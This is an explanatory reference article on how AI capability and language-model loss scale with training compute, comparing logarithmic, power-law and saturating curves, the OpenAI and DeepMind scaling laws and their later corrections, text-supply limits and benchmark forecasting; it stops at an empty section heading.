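# Logarithmic and power-law returns of AI capability to compute

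## Compute, capability and the shape of diminishing returns

Artificial intelligence systems have become more capable as their developers have used more computing power, or compute. On most measures, each equal step in capability has required multiplying compute by a roughly constant factor. If the last step took ten times as much compute, the next takes ten times as much again. Today's largest computations are many factors of ten below what physics permits, so many steps remain if each factor of ten yields one. The growing expense can still be read as a warning that progress must soon stop, because expenses that multiply at every step outrun any budget.

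Suppose each step requires a tenfold increase in compute, and compute can still grow tenfold k times. Then k steps remain, and the last one accounts for nine-tenths of the final compute. Whether those steps amount to a lot or almost nothing depends on the curve relating compute to capability and on how fast compute can grow.

### Units of compute and of error

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, uses this unit in its methods page, *Estimation*, but counts integer operations instead for some older systems. A FLOP count measures the total work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "six orders" means a factor of a million.

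Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts its training data better. For language models, the data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) restates a common approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The factor of six covers the pass through the model that makes a prediction, the pass back that calculates corrections, and the update of the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (calculation for this reference).

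Inference compute, which a trained model uses when it works on a task, has become a second route to capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. The report says the gains are particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, and that more compute in initial training also continues to improve models.

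The basic measure of training progress is the loss, a language model's average prediction error per token, measured in nats. Lower is better. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent; at 2 nats, the probability is about 14 per cent. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. Researchers who fit curves to the loss therefore often include an irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, and call the rest the reducible loss.

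### The size of today's training runs

The largest training run in a July 2026 summary by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays newer figures from the New York Times, which run from 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to "nearly an octillion" (just under 10²⁷) for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes the company's president saying so and mentions plans for 400,000.

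These numbers are uncertain because developers often keep their training compute proprietary, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes in a question to forecasters about when someone will pass 10²⁷. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred a model's probable training compute from its benchmark scores. Such estimates are reasonable for a census of large models, but they can't be used as evidence of how capability depends on compute, because making them requires assuming that relationship.

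The growth rate of training compute is more certain than the figure for any single model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times in the July summary. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and the total increase is about a factor of 10,000. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018.

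The two record figures fit this trend badly. Astra came out about fourteen months after Grok 4. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, compute would have increased by a factor of 5^(14/12), or about 6.5, over that interval, but the published estimates differ by a factor of two (calculation for this reference). Two outside estimates for two companies' models are weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend is based on the five largest models at each date, but they are a reason not to assume that the largest known run is on the trend line.

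### Three curves

Most of what follows uses three simple formulas, in which C is compute in arbitrary units, y is a score, and logarithms are base ten.

In the formulas here, y is the test score and C is compute. If returns are logarithmic, with y = 10 + 10 log₁₀ C, each tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points. If they follow a power law, with y = 10 × C^0.301, each tenfold rise almost exactly doubles the score. If the score saturates, as on a 30-question test with y = 30 − 20 × C^−0.301, each tenfold rise almost exactly halves the distance to a perfect score. The values below are illustrative calculations for this reference.

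| Compute (units) | Logarithmic | Power law | Saturating (maximum 30) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 27.5 |

The constants make all three curves agree at 1 and at 10 units. Someone with only those two measurements could not tell which curve had produced them. The choice of curve would hardly matter for a forecast one step ahead, but it would largely determine a distant one. At a million units, the formulas give 70, 640 and 29.7.

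The saturating formula in the last column has the same form as the usual curve relating loss to compute, turned upside down. Lu writes that relation as L = E + K × C^−κ, where E is the irreducible loss and K and κ are constants that researchers fit to data. Scores on real tests often also have a flat stretch at the start, when a model can answer almost nothing, which makes the curve S-shaped.

On linear axes, all three curves start steeply and then flatten, and the first three rows of the table are squeezed into the leftmost tenth of the chart. A semi-log chart has a linear axis for the score and a logarithmic axis for compute, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The logarithmic curve becomes a straight line on this chart, while the power law bends upward and the saturating curve bends over towards its ceiling. On a log-log chart, which has two logarithmic axes, the power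 law is straight and the other two curves bend downward. Checking which chart puts the data in a straight line is therefore a test of which formula fits, at least over the range of the data.

Log axes are also hard to avoid because training compute varies so widely between models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), gives training compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, three successive OpenAI models. On a one-metre linear axis ending at GPT-4, GPT-3 would be 1.5 centimetres from the start and GPT-2 a fifth of a millimetre. Grok 4 would be 25 metres from the start on the same scale (calculation for this reference). Charts of compute over time have the same problem and also use log axes. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, plots Epoch's estimates with each vertical unit standing for a tenfold increase, so a straight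 line means exponential growth.

The three steps of the logarithmic curve look identical on a semi-log chart, so readers miss that they require 9, 90 and 900 additional units of compute. Ord makes this complaint about a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, which showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line with compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy required exponentially more compute. He points out that in computer science this pattern usually indicates a brute-force method.

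Ord's second example is a set of log-log charts from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which plot loss against compute, data and model size. The lines run from corner to corner, as they would for any power law, steep or shallow, because the axes are fitted to the data. The horizontal axes span many orders of magnitude and the vertical ones about half of one. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. Ord is right that the shape of such a line doesn't show how much compute an improvement takes, but readers can work it out from the numbers on the axes.

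### Progress per year and progress per operation

Exponential growth in compute undoes the flattening of a logarithmic curve. Let compute multiply by g every year, so that C = C₀ × g^t after t years. Put this into the general formula for logarithmic returns, y = a + b log C, and the result is

y = a + b log C₀ + (b log g) × t.

When compute grows by a factor of g each year, the score on a logarithmic curve rises by b log g a year. While compute grows fivefold a year, log g is 0.7, and the logarithmic curve in the table gains 7 points a year. The power law gains 62 per cent a year, since 5^0.301 is 1.62, and the saturating curve's distance from its maximum shrinks by 38 per cent a year. If compute grew instead by a fixed 9 units a year, the three steps of the logarithmic curve would take 1, 10 and 100 years (calculations for this reference).

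Real data look something like this. Epoch AI's dashboard reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. If training compute caused all of that gain, its growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year implies a return of 20 points per tenfold increase. But models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year on the same dashboard, which is a reason to doubt that training compute was the only cause. Better algorithms and more inference compute also contribute, and a straight line over time cannot separate their effects from those of training compute.

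AI progress can be fast per year but slow per operation. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, each generation used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and users could plainly see the improvements. In his essay for Forethought, Ord remarks that people would hope for a perceptible improvement in any field after putting in 70 times the resources. He considers the rapid expansion of companies' data centres a logistical feat, but counts it as a cost rather than a return. He also allows that the money a system earns may rise much faster than its scores, so compute that adds few points could still bring good financial returns.

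The energy and money needed for each operation also change over time. Lu expresses the energy a training run needs as its compute divided by the efficiency of the hardware and software. On this view, diminishing returns mean that further gains require increasing amounts of power, time and equipment, and Lu concludes that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Recent history suggests a weaker claim, that efficiency becomes indispensable only once spending can no longer multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, or 0.17 orders. These add up to 0.71 orders a year, almost exactly the observed growth in training compute, though the price series starts only in 2023. About three-quarters of the growth therefore came from spending more and a quarter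 from cheaper computation (calculation for this reference).

### What "diminishing returns" can mean

People who say AI shows diminishing returns may be referring to any of three findings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

In its weakest sense, "diminishing returns" means that each added unit of compute yields a smaller gain. In the table, the first nine additional units yield 10 points on every curve, or 1.1 points each. The last nine hundred yield 0.011 points each on the logarithmic curve, 0.044 on the power law and 0.003 on the saturating curve. AI therefore has diminishing returns in this sense under any of these formulas, but this does not settle whether progress will slow, since a curve of this kind is compatible with steady progress for as long as compute keeps multiplying.

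A smaller gain per multiple of compute is more serious. Successive tenfold increases in compute yield 10, 10 and 10 points on the logarithmic curve, 10, 20 and 40 on the power law, and 10, 5 and 2.5 on the saturating curve. The gain per tenfold increase determines what the remaining orders of magnitude are worth, but it depends on the scale of measurement. If a loss halves with every tenfold increase, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, the drops are 4, 2 and 1, which looks like diminishing returns. Ord prefers the reciprocal of the loss, which he calls accuracy, and on that scale the same model's score doubles each time and its gains grow. Neither scale is wrong, and the data cannot settle which to use. The multiple of compute needed to halve the loss is the same on both scales. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, so at that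 rate twelve more orders of magnitude would halve the error twice.

Finally, "diminishing returns" can mean results worse than the fitted curve predicts. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, treats this as the phrase's real meaning. Only this version of the claim would be news, because the power laws already include the poor returns that Ord describes. It is also the hardest version to establish, because a fitted curve describes one training recipe at different scales, while the public mostly sees models trained with different recipes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 may have fallen short of the curve, but it is equally possible that xAI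 lacked its rivals' improvements in method, as some of the people in the article suspect.

Even with a single training recipe, conclusions about the shape of returns depend on which formula is assumed at the start. Ord notes that the loss in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study bends away from a straight line on a log-log chart, and he interprets this as scaling even worse than a power law. But a formula that includes an irreducible loss necessarily produces such a bend, even though the reducible part follows a power law exactly.

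## Power-law loss curves

Most forecasts of how much more compute will improve AI rely on two papers, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. Both groups trained many fairly small models, fitted power laws to the losses and extrapolated. Their curves nearly coincide over the range of the experiments. They diverge widely at the scale of Grok 4, because the loss falls towards zero in OpenAI's formula but levels off at about 1.7 nats in DeepMind's.

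### OpenAI's law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, on 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, leaving out the embeddings, which are the parameters that encode the vocabulary. When the group spent each compute budget in the best way it could find, the loss followed

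L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050,

where C is training compute in FLOP (converted for this reference from the paper's own unit). Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by 3.4 per cent. The group fitted similar laws to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and a fortyfold change in the ratio of a network's width to its depth barely moved the loss.

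This formula has no term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and his co-authors saw no flattening in their data, but they knew the curve had to flatten eventually because text is partly unpredictable. Their recipe put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more text, so the compute law would at some point predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that the flattening would come near where the two laws cross, at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute figure could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. They conjectured that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. Grok 4's estimated training compute is nearly 600 times the compute at the crossing point.

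### DeepMind's law of 2022 and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which an ideal predictor of the text would still incur. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

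Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. With the best split, the reducible loss is a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), here 0.155. Parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate under this split, whereas OpenAI's group had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind tested its recommendation by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as its earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a varied test collection, though its larger training set may have included more of the test text.

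Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to OpenAI's decision not to count embedding parameters, whose share of the total is large in small models but becomes negligible as models grow. When they simulated small models with DeepMind's formula and counted parameters OpenAI's way, they got nearly the same recommendation as OpenAI. They gave a similar explanation for the low compute exponent, but also attributed it to the lack of an irreducible-loss term in OpenAI's formula. OpenAI's law thus described small models fairly well, but developers who extrapolated it to larger ones spent several years training models that were too large on too little text.

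DeepMind's fit also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got an irreducible loss of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of summing them. This also explained DeepMind's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula has a compute exponent of 0.178 and gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind had actually used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty formula implied about 70.

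### How well the formula extrapolates

DeepMind's formula has since held up under a good deal of checking. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those a standard formula gives for the same models. They refitted DeepMind's formula with three versions of the counts, and none of its five constants changed significantly.

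*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results. *Skaling* (2026) compares several loss formulas. On one set of runs, DeepMind's formula had errors about three times as large at the far end of the extrapolation as inside the fitted range, and about four times as large in a harder version of the test. The paper's own formula reduced the error at the far end by a factor of six in the harder version, but by only 6 per cent in the easier one.

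Changing the ratio of training tokens to parameters can also take a model outside the fitted range. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to models that all had the same ratio, then uses them to predict the loss of models with other ratios. DeepMind's formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average, and OpenAI's explained 50 per cent. Developers change this ratio because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run.

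According to its title, the Delphi project, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), extrapolates 300 times past the fit, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. The largest fixed compute budget in DeepMind's experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 170,000 times as much training compute. Estimating the loss of a model like Grok 4 from these curves therefore requires a long extrapolation, even though such models already exist.

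### Two extrapolations side by side

With OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the loss can be halved indefinitely, and each halving takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute. This is the factor of about a million that Ord quotes.

For DeepMind's original fit, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give the compute-only form

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155.

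The formula L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155, where C is training compute in FLOP, has been used to argue that small developers' models will catch up with those of large developers. Under this formula, halving the reducible loss takes only 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times the compute, but the total loss never falls below 1.7 nats per token. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.08 nats. The corrected fit is roughly L = 1.82 + 2,700 × C^−0.178. On that curve, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, and the reducible loss at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.05 nats. The table shows the total loss in nats per token under all three formulas (calculations for this reference).

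| Training compute (FLOP) | OpenAI 2020, no floor | DeepMind 2022, floor 1.7 | Corrected fit, floor 1.82 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 5 × 10²³ | 1.72 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.22 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| 5 × 10³² | 0.61 | 1.71 | 1.82 |

The top row is within the scale of the experiments, where the formulas agree to within 0.07 nats. That agreement is partly luck, since the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently. Three orders of magnitude higher, the formulas no longer agree, and in the bottom row OpenAI's gives about a third of the loss that the others do.

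A power law that leaves out the floor can predict losses that may be unreachable on ordinary text. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) uses an exponent of 0.048 to calculate that cutting loss from 1.0 to 0.68 nats would take 3,000 times more compute. At a loss of 0.68, a model typically gives the correct token about a 50 per cent chance. Under either version of DeepMind's formula, no amount of compute would reduce the loss even to 1.0 nats.

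The uncertainty in the floor is large compared with the reducible loss above it. The original and corrected estimates differ by 0.12 nats, more than the entire reducible loss of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on either curve. A standard error of 0.03 implies a 95 per cent range of about 0.06 nats in each direction, which also exceeds the 0.05 nats that remain. As a stress test, Schaeffer and colleagues changed every model's parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction, about the size of the smallest model, and the fitted floor moved between 1.57 and 1.90. These fits are too imprecise to determine whether today's largest models have achieved nearly all of the possible improvement in loss or only most of it.

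The floor also depends on the mixture of training text. Measured in bits per byte, Chinchilla's loss on computer code from GitHub was half its loss on one collection of books and less than a third of its loss on a set of mathematics problems. Because the floor is a fitted constant, it may also include a component of the loss that is still declining, but too slowly for experiments at this scale to detect.

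### Ord's twentieth power

Ord bases his argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* on the exponent of 0.05. He measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so accuracy rises as the twentieth root of compute, and the compute needed rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. The powers for data and parameters are 11 and 13. Ord points out that computer scientists usually call a problem tractable when the resources needed to solve it grow as a power of its size, but that the powers they meet are rarely above 3. He argues that a twentieth power would therefore rarely count as tractable.

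Ord's arithmetic is right for OpenAI's formula, but the exponent of 20 depends on leaving out the floor, the loss that training cannot remove. On DeepMind's original curve, the compute needed rises locally as the 23rd power of accuracy, as Ord defines it, at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and as the 147th power at 5 × 10²⁶. If accuracy instead means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the power is 6.5 at every scale (calculations for this reference). So Ord's figure understates how steeply compute must rise to reduce the total loss of today's largest models, and greatly overstates how steeply it must rise to reduce the part that training can still remove.

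The size of the improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, a million times the compute halves the loss from 6 nats to 3, which raises the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent, a twentyfold improvement. This choice of scale also weakens the comparison with computer science, where the size of a problem is given, because the reciprocal of the loss is only one of many measures of quality. Ord's qualitative point still holds, since improvement on every one of these scales requires multiplying compute.

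Loss is also an imperfect measure of what users care about. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, object that it measures only the probability of the correct token, not whether a wrong token ranks higher. If a model always outputs its most probable token, raising the correct token's probability from 30 to 32 per cent changes the output when the nearest rival is at 31, but reduces the loss on that token by only 0.06 nats. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, observe that loss can also fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves, stalls or gets worse.

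An average over all text gives little weight to anything rare. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1 to 90 per cent. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average falls by only 0.0045. Learning 10 to 17 such skills would use up the 0.05 to 0.08 nats left at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each skill mattered for one token in 100,000, it would take 1,000 to 1,700 (calculations for this reference). Some of these skills could be very valuable, since a step in a proof or a diagnosis takes up no more text than small talk.

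Another way to judge the size of such a gap, used by Gundlach and colleagues, is to calculate how much text an ideal observer needs on average to identify the better of two models with 95 per cent reliability. The observer sees the probabilities that both models assign to each token. The number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. To tell a model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from a perfect predictor, the observer would need only 34 tokens on DeepMind's original curve and 56 on the corrected one (calculation for this reference), which is a sentence or two. A gap of a few hundredths of a nat is small relative to the total loss, but the observer could still detect it in almost any paragraph.

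None of this proves that a model would gain valuable skills from reducing the loss by the last few hundredths. The remaining loss might equally come from names and dates that the model has only partly memorized. Which is closer to the truth depends on why the loss follows a power law.

### Why a power law?

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they help predict text. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies. Once a model has learned the n most common skills, the skills it lacks add a loss proportional to the sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, this part of the loss is a power law in parameters with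 exponent a.

The theory implies that the loss curve in the corrected DeepMind fit, where the exponent for parameters is 0.348, greatly understates the growth in a model's skills. Halving the parameter term takes about 7 times the parameters, and the larger model would have 7 times as many skills. Since the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, each tenfold increase in compute would about triple the number of skills (calculations for this reference). The newer skills are rarer, though not necessarily less useful. The curve should continue as long as the frequencies of the unlearned skills follow the same pattern. It would end when a model had learned everything needed to predict its training text, and a model of any size would still lack skills that the text never requires.

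Sharma and Kaplan derived the exponent from geometry. They treat every passage of text as a point on a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent way passages can vary. A network with N parameters divides the surface into about N cells and approximates the right prediction within each. The width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). With a straight-line approximation, the error in a cell shrinks as the square of its width, and the loss shrinks as the square of the error, so the exponent is 4/d. When d is large, the loss falls slowly because narrowing the cells in every direction takes an enormous number of them. Bahri and colleagues extended similar reasoning to the amount of data.

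On the geometric account, more compute gives a finer version of the same map. The exponent should therefore stay constant while the data stay the same, and the last hundredths of a nat of loss should not correspond to a set of separate skills still to be learned. A change in the data could make the exponent better or worse. The theory is hard to test on language because the implied dimension depends heavily on the fit. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 gives 53 dimensions, while the corrected DeepMind exponent gives 11 or 12 (calculation for this reference).

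Recent experiments support parts of both accounts. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. The paper derives the usual form of scaling law from the way word frequencies fall off, and its curves closely match results on real text, which fits the idea that models learn common things first. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports scaling laws in Transformers trained on random walks through networks of points, even where the data had no power-law structure. A skewed distribution of skills may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a power law.

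Forecasters would most like a theory that gives the exponent in advance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to have the first such theory for language models limited by their training data. Their formula has no adjustable constants and predicts the exponent from how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. It matched the exponents measured on a dataset of children's stories and another of Wikipedia articles. The experiments were small, but they suggest that the exponent depends largely on the data, in which case more compute alone will not improve it.

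Better methods may also be possible. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both of their exponents are below one half, the value that theory suggests for some simpler networks and training procedures. They urged researchers to raise them. If both reached one half, the compute exponent would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 49 (calculation for this reference). Ord argues in his Forethought essay that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn to reason without reading the whole internet.

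### When the text runs out

All of these curves assume that the supply of fresh text grows with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that compute-optimal training takes 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model with one trillion parameters, and 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one with ten trillion. Each hundredfold increase in compute thus requires about ten times as much text.

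Under the formula, additional compute reduces loss less once the supply of training text stops growing. On the corrected fit, the best use of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a model with 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.047 nats, split almost equally between the parameter and data penalties. If the text stays at 36 trillion tokens and all further compute goes into parameters, the data penalty remains 0.023 nats, so even infinite compute can only halve the reducible loss. With unlimited text, 49 times the compute would halve it. With 750 times the compute, the reducible loss falls to 0.025 nats if the text supply is fixed and to 0.014 nats if it is unlimited (calculations for this reference).

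A developer can also train on the same text several times, but the standard curves give little information about how much that helps. The runs behind DeepMind's fit all used less than one full pass over the data. Chinchilla's training repeated only two of its six sources, covering a large collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Kaplan and colleagues did train repeatedly on fixed subsets of their text, and found that the loss on new text fell and then rose as the model began to fit peculiarities of the sample. They stopped each run at its lowest loss, and these minimum losses followed the data law with its exponent of 0.095.

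On a chart of loss against compute, a shortage of text looks the same as an approach to the irreducible loss. In both cases the curve flattens towards a level that more compute cannot lower, but when the cause is a shortage of text, more text would lower that level. On the corrected fit, halving the data penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens.

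## From loss to benchmark scores

Most people judge a model by its benchmark scores and never see its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0 and 100 per cent. The score usually starts flat, because the weakest models do no better than guessing, and it flattens again near its maximum even if the model keeps improving.

Between the two flat stretches, the score rises steeply. Most benchmarks contain a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. If models master them roughly in that order as compute grows, the share of correct answers traces an S against the logarithm of compute. A common formula for such a curve uses the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Take, for example,

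score = logistic(2(log₁₀ C − m)),

where m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model gets half the questions right. The factor of 2 sets the steepness and is only an illustration (calculations for this reference).

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Score (%) | Points gained from the last tenfold increase | Error rate (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | | 98.2 |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 88.1 |
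| 1 | 50.0 | 38.1 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The curve takes 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Between 20 and 80 per cent, it stays within 2 points of a straight line that gains 43 points per tenfold increase in compute, so someone with data only from that range would conclude that returns are logarithmic. The same line reaches 100 per cent at 14 times the compute needed for 50 per cent, where the curve has reached only 91 per cent.

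When a model already scores 99 per cent, another tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.9 points, but it cuts the error rate about sevenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 730. The chance of getting a hundred correct answers in a row rises from 37 to 87 per cent. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 everywhere on this curve, so a score that flattens near the top may reflect the test's maximum score rather than slower improvement in the model.

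### How well compute predicts scores

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, found that scores averaged over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. When he extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute, his forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points on a large collection of tasks and by about 18 points on individual tasks. He also modelled scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, as an S-curve in training compute.

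Gundlach and colleagues updated that MMLU curve, using loss in place of compute. Their curve levels off at 80 per cent because no model in their data scored higher. They acknowledge that a higher ceiling would change their estimate of how large a lead the best models can gain over small ones, and that models may appear to converge on a test only because the test is narrow.

The usual forecasting method has two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. The forecaster first fits loss to compute and then fits benchmark scores to loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the first step grow in the second. Working at Apple, they fitted accuracy directly to compute with the formula

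−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, after an adjustment for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This also gives an S-curve. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the direct method missed by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by more than 4.

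These forecasts are good, but they cover less than a tenfold increase in compute. Grok 4 used more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest model in the test. The forecasts also assume that the training data stay the same. When the Apple team trained models on web text alone, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

Other attempts have gone less well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in an experiment could alter the trend completely. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict scores without assuming any particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points. Logistic curves, which they criticize, were not far off either, with an average error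 of 3.6 points.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong answers too. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40 per cent. It gets the question right if the other three options have 20 per cent each, but wrong if one of them has 45 per cent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this dependence on the wrong answers as the reason that scores are less predictable than loss. A forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which the loss does not measure.

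Loss predicts benchmark scores fairly well as long as developers keep the training data fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the relationship then holds across changes in model size, network design and the way text is split into tokens. But developers routinely change their data between model generations, so a curve fitted to one generation may not hold for the next.

### Sudden abilities

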